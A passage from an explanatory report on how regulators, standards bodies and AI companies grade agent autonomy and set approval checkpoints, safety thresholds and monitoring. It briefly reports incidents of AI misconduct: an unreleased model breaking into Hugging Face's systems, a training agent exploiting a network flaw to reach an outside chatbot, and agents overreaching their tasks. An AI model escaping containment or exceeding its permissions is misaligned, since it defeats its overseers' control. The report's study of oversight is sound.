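EU data protection law treats autonomy as a category. With some exceptions, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Suppose a recruitment agent rejects 40 applicants and books interviews for the other ten. The rejections probably fall under the rule, but choosing interview times does not. The category applies to each decision, so the rule can cover some of an agent's decisions and not others.

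A company might try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on each rejection. The EU's Court of Justice considered a related problem in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. SCHUFA produced credit scores automatically, and banks used them to decide whether to lend. The court held that producing a score could itself be an automated decision if the bank relied on it heavily, even if a person made the final lending decision.

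UK regulators also look for "meaningful human involvement", according to *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The forum brings together the UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators. The word "meaningful" makes the rule harder to evade but harder to check. An inspector can see from a log that someone clicked a button, but to judge whether the involvement was meaningful, the inspector also has to find out what that person knew and whether they could realistically have refused.

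### Singapore separates autonomy from access to tools

Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026 (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*). The current version, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA)'s *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), dates from May and draws on feedback from more than 60 companies.

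IMDA separates an agent's "action-space", which is what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is how free it is to choose its way of reaching a goal. Autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and on how much people are involved. An agent that must follow a detailed procedure therefore has less autonomy than one told to use its own judgement, even if nobody approves either agent's actions.

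For human involvement, IMDA adapts the five user roles proposed by Feng and colleagues. It drops the numbers and the consultant role, which leaves four arrangements:

- The agent proposes, and a person approves every action.
- The agent and the person work together, and the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as any payment.
- The agent does the work and needs approval only at critical steps, such as payments above a set amount.
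- The agent does the work and a person observes, perhaps by checking a record afterwards.

An office would learn more from these descriptions than from "Level 4". The office agent would need approval to pay the overdue invoice under the second arrangement, while under the third, whether it needed approval would depend on the amount.

IMDA then makes autonomy one of several factors in a risk assessment. Autonomy, the complexity of the task and exposure to outside systems affect how likely an error is. Access to sensitive data, the range of possible actions and whether those actions can be reversed affect how bad an error would be. IMDA gives no formula for combining likelihood and severity, but the simplest way is to multiply them. Suppose a payment agent follows a strict procedure and makes one error in 1,000 payments, at an average cost of $20,000. A second agent summarises meetings without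 a set procedure and makes one error in 50 summaries, which costs $10 to fix. The expected cost is $20 per payment and $0.20 per summary, so the less autonomous agent carries 100 times the risk per task.

Listing autonomy only under likelihood understates its effect. An unwatched agent may repeat an error 300 times before someone notices, which makes the damage worse as well as more likely. IMDA similarly warns elsewhere in the framework that agents may act too fast for people to stop them.

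### Approval checkpoints

IMDA recommends that organisations require approval at significant points, which can include:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- anything else the user wants to check, such as purchases above a certain price

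The office agent would therefore stop for approval before sending its email or making its payment, but not before reading files or editing the draft. This works well for an agent that sends one email a month. A customer service agent that sends 400 a day would produce 400 approval requests, and the person answering them would soon stop reading them. IMDA recognises this danger and suggests tracking how quickly people respond and how often they refuse. If the approver can't be reached, it advises refusing the action by default. This default also gives the agent a fallback, which many autonomy scales leave out.

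Two companies in the framework use numbers, in very different ways. Dayos, an automation company, scores each type of IT request by how much harm an error could do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles password resets by itself, repairs failed connections only with an engineer's approval, and never handles security changes. These three tiers cover 60%, 30% and 10% of requests respectively, so a single agent works under all three.

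The drug company MSD instead assigns each agent one of five "levels of agency", which determines how much review it gets. Lower-level agents go through a light process, mid-level agents need an impact assessment, and higher-level agents may need a technical design review and further testing. MSD has 75,000 employees, so it needs a quick way to sort proposals. The levels also reflect an agent's permissions, data and human oversight, which makes them closer to a risk rating than to a measure of autonomy. That suits sorting proposals, but two agents may be at the same level for different reasons.

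### The UK's loops and its five levels

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI* on August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes it as interim advice that formal guidance will eventually replace. The NCSC wants organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before they choose technical controls. According to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026), the agency also wants them to limit the agent's access, monitor it and be able to shut it down immediately.

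The NCSC describes human involvement with the terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop", which are familiar from weapons policy but can still cause confusion. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, uses "in the loop" for agents that only suggest, "on the loop" for agents that need approval for each step, and "out of the loop" for agents that act alone. In Human Rights Watch's usage, however, a person who approves each step is "in the loop". The difference may come from Heaton's summary rather than from the NCSC, but an office that used these terms in a policy would need to define them.

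The NCSC had already co-written *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with agencies from Australia, the US, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance, hosted by Australia's ASD's ACSC, also suggests that organisations consider whether they could eliminate a repetitive, low-value process before giving it to an agent. *Interagency AI agent guidance*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, says that organisations should increase an agent's access or autonomy in stages. For riskier systems, it recommends keeping a person in the loop and says that organisations may also require several agents to agree before any of them acts. Under this approach, an organisation adjusts an agent's autonomy as it gains experience, so a rating from the first month may be wrong a few months later.

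The DRCF's paper, published in March, does contain a five-level scale:

1. A tool does only what its user asks at that moment.
2. An assistant plans a few steps and proposes what to do next.
3. An operator handles a limited workflow from start to finish once its user authorises it.
4. A collaborator starts and coordinates work without constant prompting, but needs approval for high-impact decisions.
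5. An autonomous actor makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help.

No duty depends on these levels, and the DRCF states that the paper does not indicate current or future policy. Even so, the law firm Ashurst told clients that the taxonomy matters. Someone who also knows the scale by Feng and colleagues could easily misread the DRCF's taxonomy, because in that scale the "operator" is the user of a Level 1 agent.

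The scale also shows how quickly levels can become outdated. In March, the DRCF called collaborators mostly theoretical. Two months later, IMDA's framework described the software company Stability Solutions, whose 26 agents run around the clock, fix network problems, plan projects and write code. These agents sound much more like collaborators than operators. A legal duty that began at the fourth level could have applied to an ordinary company by May, even if it might have looked like preparation for the future in March.

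Companies that spoke to the DRCF asked for rules based on outcomes and tied to different levels of autonomy, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). The law firm Wiggin adds that the companies wanted regulators to consider both what a system does and how autonomous it is, rather than simply divide agents from other software.

### Autonomy is not a defence

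Most regulators agree that an organisation remains responsible when its agent causes harm. The DRCF's March paper says that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish organisational responsibility for legal compliance". On October 30 the same four regulators issued a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for consumers, according to DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). In November the UK's Financial Conduct Authority reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported.

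California has put a version of this principle into law. Under AB 316, signed in October 2025, a defendant who developed or used an AI system can't argue as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as Forkast's *What is agent compliance* explains. If an agent sends one customer's records to another, the company can't escape liability by saying the agent chose the recipient. The first customer still has to prove the rest of the case, and the company can still argue, for example, that the mistake caused no loss.

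Under such a rule, an agent's level doesn't affect whether the defence is available, but it may still matter in deciding whether the company was careless. A court could reasonably expect more safeguards around an agent that makes payments on its own than around one that only drafts them. Research by the UK's competition regulator similarly found that greater autonomy "also brings greater responsibility", according to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026).

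Deciding which company is responsible for an agent can be difficult. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* says that the developer, the business deploying the agent or the user may have chosen how often the agent asks for approval. If a vendor switches off approval prompts by default and a customer never changes the setting, both have contributed to the agent's autonomy. An autonomy level would describe how independently the agent acts, but not who chose the settings.

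A draft US bill avoids the problem by basing an agent's duty on what it can access. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Warner (2026), an agent with access to a user's email, shopping accounts and credit cards would have to act in a "fiduciary-like manner", which means putting the user's interests first. This would apply whether or not the agent asks before each purchase. That makes sense for a duty of loyalty, because an agent can steer its user towards a bad deal even if the user makes the final decision.

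### What the standards bodies number

The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, is a vocabulary for AI and has an official table of automation levels:

| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | The operator fully controls the system |
| 1 | Assistance | The system assists an operator |
| 2 | Partial automation | Some sub-functions are automated, under outside control |
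| 3 | Conditional automation | The system does specific work while someone stands ready to take over |
| 4 | High automation | The system does parts of its mission without outside intervention |
| 5 | Full automation | The system does its whole mission without outside intervention |
| 6 | Autonomy | The system can change its own goals or intended area of use without outside oversight |

The ISO standard reserves the word "autonomy" for Level 6. An agent that pays every invoice without asking anyone but can't change its own goals is therefore fully automated, not autonomous. Under the EU's definition, the same agent is autonomous, and so is a much simpler program that only makes recommendations. A company could truthfully tell a customer that its agent is not autonomous by the ISO definition while complying with EU rules that treat it as having some autonomy.

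The table is also hard to apply to an agent with mixed permissions. The office agent's file edits suggest Level 4, but its emails and payments suggest Level 2. The standard is meant to give people a common vocabulary. It would need a procedure for classifying such agents before a law could rely on it.

In the US, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It covers security, agents' identities and how well different agents work together, which matter at any level of autonomy. Researchers at UC Berkeley have extended NIST's voluntary AI risk framework to agents. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight*, organisations that follow their version need policies on tool access and on which decisions they delegate. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* 2.0, from September 2025, does recommend grading AI systems, but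 by risk, based on where people use them, how intelligent they are and how widely they are deployed.

### Would a numbered scale make better law?

The best argument for a numbered scale is that it would give companies certainty. Under Article 14, a small company has to work out how much oversight suits its agent, and may not learn it was wrong until a regulator objects. With a rule such as "agents at Level 4 and above need an annual audit", the company would know what to do. A scale would also help regulators, who can't study thousands of agents one by one.

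These benefits depend on people agreeing on an agent's level, which is difficult if the same agent can plausibly be at Level 2 or Level 4. Some other numbers, such as a limit on transfers, are much easier to check. The data company Terminal 3 uses an agent to run its payroll, and before each monthly run the head of human resources caps the total it can transfer. The hardware blocks any action outside the agent's authority and records the attempt. An inspector could test the cap in minutes without deciding how autonomous the agent is.

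A numbered scale would also give companies a reason to design agents to qualify for a particular level, as the dispute over Tesla's choice of Level 2 shows. If an agent needed a licence to act without human approval, its developer could add an "approve all" button at the start of each job, or split the agent into several smaller ones, each just below the threshold. On the scale by Feng and colleagues, the developer could also count a supervising AI as the user. Regulators could judge an agent by how it works in practice rather than by its level, as the court did with SCHUFA's credit scores, but they would have to examine each case and would lose much of the certainty that made a scale attractive.

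A rule that required a person to approve every action would be easy to check, but Anthropic advises against such rules. Anthropic has a commercial interest, but its advice is supported by its experiment, in which people stopped few of the dangerous commands. IMDA, which regulates and promotes Singapore's technology sector, also considers continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale.

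Other evidence supports human review. ICAEW, an accountants' professional body, says in its *Cyber roundup* that the UK AI Security Institute identified human review as critical to limiting the damage in its report on an incident in a test of AI agents. These findings are compatible if people review fewer actions and have the time and knowledge to judge them. The EU's two-person rule for biometric matches and IMDA's checkpoints focus on particular actions, so neither conflicts with Anthropic's advice.

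A number is safest in rules where a mistake has minor consequences. For example, if a rule required companies to declare each agent's level in a public register, a company could correct a wrong entry.

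## Levels in AI companies' safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written a safety framework that lists capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company plans stronger safeguards. Most of these thresholds rank what a model could do, regardless of what its users allow it to do. Several are easy to mistake for autonomy levels because they have names such as "High" and mention autonomous work.

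OpenAI rates its GPT-6.2 Astra model "High" for AI self-improvement and "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The ratings apply to the model, so they are the same whether a customer approves every command or none.

### Why Anthropic gave up numbered levels for future models

In 2023, Anthropic's first policy paired levels of capability with AI Safety Levels, the safeguards each level required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time.

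According to the change history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one early threshold covered a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded this threshold to a checkpoint that prompts more testing, because it no longer thought the ability alone required stronger safeguards. In March 2025, the company stopped promising to define the next level in advance, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The current version, from July 2026, uses AI Safety Levels only for safeguards that already exist. For more capable models, it calls for a strong argument that the risk is under control, though Anthropic admits that developers may disagree about what counts as a good one.

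Two of the policy's four current thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and a third concerns automated research. The fourth, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, comes closest to describing an agent's autonomy in use. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some ability to pursue goals autonomously and hide what they are doing. The first two conditions depend on the setting, so a model could meet them inside an AI company, where it helps train its successors, but not in an office where it drafts reports.

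### Thresholds for AI that does AI research

All three companies worry about AI that speeds up AI development, because other dangerous abilities could then emerge faster than safeguards. The OpenAI rows below are based on its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and the Google DeepMind rows on its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Threshold | What reaches it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
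| Anthropic, automated R&D | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or automation doubles the pace of AI progress | Plans for detailed logs of AI development, tighter security, alignment tests and outside review |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI could fully automate AI research, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the usual time | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
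| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security and a safety review |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Stronger security still and a safety review |

OpenAI combines automated tests with deeper investigations. Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests, which should raise an alert before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic has to judge the pace of progress across several models.

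Anthropic illustrates a doubling with a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the pace has doubled if one year brings that much. The new pace must be double what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also double the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, caused much of the increase, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

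None of these definitions depends on whether a person approves the AI's actions. A company could double its pace with agents that ask for approval before every experiment, if researchers answered quickly.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a share-offering document that it had met its threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The two statements are compatible because the threshold covers expected progress as well as a single model's abilities.

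An earlier outside review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from figures in the private version of the report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is surely smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so a yes-or-no answer about the threshold conveys much less than the estimate.

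When a model meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to record all critical development work and have AI search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. If a risk report on such a model leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see the fuller version.

### OpenAI's ratings and its five stages

OpenAI's threshold for cybersecurity does refer to human involvement. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, says Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". A security company could still require Astra to ask permission before every test without changing its rating.

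OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had a category called "model autonomy". The 2025 version replaced it with AI self-improvement and moved long-range autonomy to a list of topics for further research. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced another rewrite in August, after finding that Astra might reach Critical and after an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

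Discussions of AI levels often mention a separate list of five stages, which OpenAI showed its staff, according to a July 2024 Bloomberg report: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. The last stage means AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI placed itself at the first stage, close to the second, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that the o1 model had reached the second. People may still use the stages as informal shorthand, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't use them. They would also be a poor guide to permissions, because an agent that asks before every action and one that never asks would both be at the third stage.

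### METR's time horizon

METR measures capability on a continuous scale instead of in levels. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, in time taken by a skilled person, that a model completes at a chosen success rate. The tasks mostly involve software and AI research. METR times people on many of them and runs each model about eight times on each task. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's success from the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The curve can be written as

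*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon at a 50% success rate, 14 hours 30 minutes. Its horizon at 80% was only 1 hour 3 minutes. These two figures give *b* ≈ 0.53, and the rest of the table is calculated using this value.

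| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 9 seconds | 99% |
| 1 hour 3 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 14 hours 30 minutes | 50% |
| 40 hours | 37% |

The nine-second figure is an extrapolation and shouldn't be taken literally, but it illustrates how much the horizon depends on the required success rate. An office might accept draft reports that are wrong a third of the time, but it wouldn't accept that error rate for payments.

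The estimates for long tasks are also uncertain. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and increased the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others. The upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the central estimate. Companies have since released stronger models, so the measurement depends even more on long tasks.

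A 14-hour time horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 14 hours. A model may finish the same tasks in minutes, so the horizon doesn't show how long an agent works or how long anyone leaves it alone. How long an agent runs also depends on its permissions and its user, and the median Claude Code turn in Anthropic's usage study lasted under a minute. An office could use the time horizon to help decide which jobs to give an agent, but it would still have to decide which actions need approval.

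### The agent that needs one click

Feng and colleagues object that benchmarks mostly count tasks an agent completes without help. Under a safety threshold based on such a benchmark, an agent that needs one click of approval could count as safer than one that needs none.

Suppose a company tests two agents on 20 attacks against practice computer systems and applies stronger safeguards to any agent that completes at least half of them. Agent A completes 12 alone. Agent B could complete 18 but stops once in each attack to ask for approval.

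| | Nobody approves | Someone approves |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Agent B | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

If nobody is there to click, only A reaches the threshold. A criminal would prefer B and would happily click 18 times.

Defenders of capability thresholds can reply that such a test should estimate the worst case, so testers should approve every request or switch off the prompts, as an attacker would. B would then score 18. OpenAI applied similar reasoning before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. It retrained the model adversarially to see whether a malicious user could raise its abilities in areas such as biology or cybersecurity to High.

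The reply works well for an approval prompt, which is only a setting, but less well if the agent needs real help, such as a hint about which flaw to try. Testers then have to decide how skilled the attacker is. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons include the attacker's skill in the definition. One covers AI that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, so the model doesn't have to succeed alone. Anthropic's test for faster research also counts progress that people and AI make together. Feng and colleagues' objection therefore applies to thresholds that require unaided work, but not to every threshold in these frameworks.

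A worst-case test can also underestimate a model. Constantin reports, citing OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the company had underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face and so was not monitoring it. OpenAI now requires monitoring of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on all models at least as capable as one it calls Sol. This adds roughly 20% to the computing cost. The rule still depends on an estimate of capability, but OpenAI no longer waits for a model to look exceptionally dangerous before monitoring it.

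### Reviews before staff use and public release

Some safeguards depend on where a model is used. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outside users. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move between these stages. The table draws on a summary in the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

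| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated systems without live internet access | Containment and monitoring |
| Staff use | In real work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | Alignment tests, filters against misuse, monitoring |
| Release | With outside people and organisations | Alignment tests, filters, investigations of misuse |

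Autonomy doesn't rise steadily from one of these stages to the next. During training, a model may take a huge number of actions that nobody checks individually. Researchers can also use larger teams of agents than the public gets. OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. When staff start using the model, people may see more of its actions, but its mistakes can reach live systems. OpenAI therefore generally requires employees who use Codex to have a reviewer model check risky actions.

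An incident on September 20 showed why OpenAI doesn't rely on isolation alone. During training, an agent exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. Its new control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but a person or an automatic monitor still has to recognise the problem and give the order.

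Anthropic and Google DeepMind also address internal use. Anthropic's risk reports must cover any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, even if the public never gets access to it. This is one of the few rules in the frameworks that depend on how autonomously a model is actually working. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also describes a review before internal deployment. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research.

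Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* separates the amount of AI research that AI performs from people's ability to oversee and stop AI agents. Both could increase if better monitoring let staff safely delegate more work. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that independent assessors inside AI companies examine agents' permissions and monitoring as well as the models' alignment.

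After release, customers make many of these decisions. OpenAI can still block dangerous requests and investigate misuse, but an office can connect the model to its payment tool in an afternoon without a comparable review.

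## Giving the level to the action instead of the agent

Before an office connects an agent to its payment tool, it has to decide which payments the agent may make alone. A level for the whole agent doesn't settle that. The systems described so far attach their levels or categories to very different things:

| System | What gets the level or category | Designed or measured | What it leaves out | What depends on it |
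|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten levels of 1978 | One decision shared by a person and a computer | Designed | The machine's other decisions | Design choices |
| SAE driving levels | A driving feature in use | Designed | How well the feature drives | Some crash reports and test permits |
| ALFUS human independence | An unmanned vehicle on a mission | Measured | Mission and surroundings, which have their own scores | Nothing binding |
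| US weapons directive | A weapon and the way operators use it | Designed | How well the operator judges a target | Review by senior officials |
| Five user roles | An agent | Designed, with a proposed test | The agent's tools and its list of actions that need approval | Proposed certificates |
| Claude Code and Codex permissions | An action | Designed | How well the approver checks | Whether the action goes ahead |
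| EU data protection law | A decision about a person | Judged from practice | The agent's other actions | That person's rights |
| AI companies' thresholds | A model | Measured | What customers allow | The company's safeguards |

In general, a level leaves out more when it is assigned to something larger. The systems that assign levels to the smallest units are those that decide something about a single step, such as whether a command runs or whether software may reject a job applicant by itself.

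### One agent at several levels

One can write the level of an action as *L*(*a*, *c*), where *a* is the kind of action and *c* is the context, such as which file the agent opens or who receives its email. Giving the whole agent one level replaces all the values of this function with a single number.

The security specialist Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, adapted SAE's driving levels so that they apply to kinds of action:

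- **Manual (0):** a person does all the work
- **Advisory (1):** the AI recommends or drafts, and a person acts
- **Supervised (2):** the AI acts once a person approves
- **Conditional (3):** the AI acts within set limits, and a person handles exceptions
- **Independent (4):** the AI acts alone, and a person audits its work afterwards

In the next table, the usual cases follow the office agent's permissions described earlier. The unusual cases are stricter rules that a careful office might add.

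| Kind of action | Usual case | Level | Unusual case | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Spending files | Independent | Salary files | Supervised |
| Edit | The draft report | Conditional | Another team's files | Supervised |
| Run a script | Totals the spending | Conditional | Sends data outside the office | Supervised |
| Email | To the team | Supervised | To a customer | Advisory |
| Pay | A known supplier | Supervised | A supplier with new bank details | Advisory |

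Edits are Conditional because the agent may change only the draft, and scripts are Conditional because the user handles any that the reviewer model blocks.

Suppose one month's report takes 20 reads, 30 edits, 8 scripts, one email and one payment. The most common level is Conditional, which covers 38 of the 60 actions. The highest is Independent and the lowest is Supervised. Any of these would mislead someone if it were used to describe the whole agent. An office that used the lowest level might set aside time for 60 approvals when only two are needed. An office that used the highest might reject the agent as too risky, even though the agent works at that level only when reading. The most common level leaves out the email and the payment. If the invoice turns out to have new bank details, the lowest level drops to Advisory halfway through the job, even though nobody has changed the agent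 or its settings.

Real products have the same spread. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three tiers in Operator, a browser agent from OpenAI. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Feng and colleagues rated Operator as a Level 2 agent, whose user is a collaborator. Level 2 fits the second tier fairly well, but the confirmations seem closer to Level 4, and a task that the agent declines has no level.

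### The best case for one number

A defender of single levels can answer that Level 4 already covers mixed permissions, since an approver signs off only consequential actions. The office agent is then a Level 4 agent, just as a director who signs only the large cheques is an approver, even though staff make small purchases alone. The level describes the whole arrangement and doesn't have to match every action.

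This is a good answer to the complaint that the office agent has no level, but it gives very different agents the same level. Suppose one coding agent asks before any use of the network, which is one of the points where OpenAI has Codex ask, and another asks only before deleting a production database. Both are at Level 4, because each has a list of consequential actions that the user must approve.

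Suppose a night's work takes 500 actions, of which 40 use the network and none deletes a database. The first agent stops at each of the 40 network actions, so its user has to stay up to respond. The second never stops, so its user can sleep but may wake to find the company's code on a public website.

If the database is on another machine, the first agent, like the second, must ask before accessing it. The first agent then asks about everything the second asks about and much more, so the second is clearly more autonomous. The second would also count as more autonomous under the definition in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), under which low-autonomy agents pause for approval at frequent checkpoints.

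The defender could add the list to the label, as in "Level 4, asks before network access", much as SAE adds an operational design domain. Even so, a reader can work out the level from the list, but not the other way around.

### Why less human involvement can mean less harm

Many people want a level because they expect it to indicate risk. Cloud Security Alliance's *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* gives a reason for doubt: an agent that monitors systems by itself but can only read poses different risks from one that can write but needs approval each time. A simple formula shows what else matters. For each kind of action, let *n* be the number of actions, *p* the chance that one is harmful, *h* the average cost of a harmful one, and *r* the share of harmful ones that the reviewer stops. The expected harm is the sum over all kinds:

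*H* = Σ *n* × *p* × *h* × (1 − *r*)

The figures below are invented for a month of a busier office agent, before any review.

| Kind of action | *n* | *p* | *h* | *n* × *p* × *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | $200 | $200 |
| Edit | 1,000 | 1 in 500 | $50 | $100 |
| Run a script | 400 | 1 in 200 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Email | 50 | 1 in 100 | $1,000 | $500 |
| Pay | 20 | 1 in 100 | $5,000 | $1,000 |

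Nobody reviews the reads and edits, so their $300 stays the same in every setting. The other $3,500 depends on the reviewer. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers supplies one pair of values for *r*, and *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) supplies another. In Yan's study, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions. Seven of these went beyond the agent's task, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling.

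| Who reviews scripts, emails and payments | Source of *r* | *r* | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0 | $3,800 |
| A person | Anthropic | 13.6% | $3,324 |
| A reviewer model | Anthropic | 89% | $685 |
| A person | Yan | 59.6% | $1,714 |
| A person, but only for actions a model picks out | Yan | 53.9% | $1,914 |

With Anthropic's rates, replacing the person with a model removes almost 80% of the expected harm, even though human involvement falls. With Yan's rates, the setting with more human involvement has slightly less expected harm. A scale based on human involvement would rank the settings the same way in both cases, so it can't rank them by risk.

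The two human rates differ too much for either to be treated as typical. Yan's participants saw plain descriptions, such as a $25 airport lounge pass, and answered at most 18 prompts, while Anthropic's testers saw shell commands, often after dozens of harmless ones. The wording of prompts probably matters a lot. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents' problems with files and found 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Effort alone doesn't guarantee a high *r* either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but often didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

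In Yan's model-assisted group, the model sent all seven overreaching actions to users, who approved 46% of them. If the software had refused every action the model sent them instead of asking, it would have stopped all seven, but it would also have blocked three of the 11 actions that the task required.

### What the calculation assumes

The result depends on several assumptions, and some of them are doubtful:

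- **The model's rate carries over from shell commands to emails and payments.** Nobody has shown this. Other tests of Anthropic's reviewer model gave rates of 83% and 93%, which would put the expected harm between $545 and $895. But a model that recognises a destructive command may not recognise a forged invoice.
- **The agent does the same work in every setting.** In fact people may give it more to do when it interrupts them less. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. With 25% more of every action, the harm under the reviewer model would be $856. The agent would have to do almost five times as much before the advantage disappeared.
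- **Refusing a harmless action costs nothing.** A reviewer that refused everything would score perfectly and be useless.
- **An average describes the harm well enough.** A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion adds only $1,000, but an office might pay far more than that to avoid it.

The formula also treats *r* as fixed, but people tire. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who catches every harmful action up to a certain number of reviews, after which the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. With a limit of 25 reviews, the reviewer catches 60% of harmful actions at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th on. In a set of 125 deliberately difficult actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when the reviewer checked all 125, compared with 42% when the reviewer checked only the riskiest 64%. This pattern follows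 from the assumed fatigue, so it isn't evidence about real people, though Anthropic's testers also got worse as their sessions went on.

If Turan is right about the pattern, an office can't set each action's level separately, because requiring approval for 40 routine scripts could make the manager less likely to notice a bad payment that follows.

### A table for security teams

Zeltser's matrix, published in August 2026, assigns levels to actions instead of to the agent. Each row is a workflow, with a separate level for each kind of action in it. A summary published by the training company SANS lists five kinds: read, write, send, spend and delete. The row also records who is accountable for the agent, where a person can step in, what harm remains possible, and what would reopen the decision.

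Zeltser's main example is an agent that removes phishing messages from staff mailboxes. A row for it might look like this, with some details filled in for illustration:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Read: Independent. Delete: Supervised |
| Accountable person | Head of email security |
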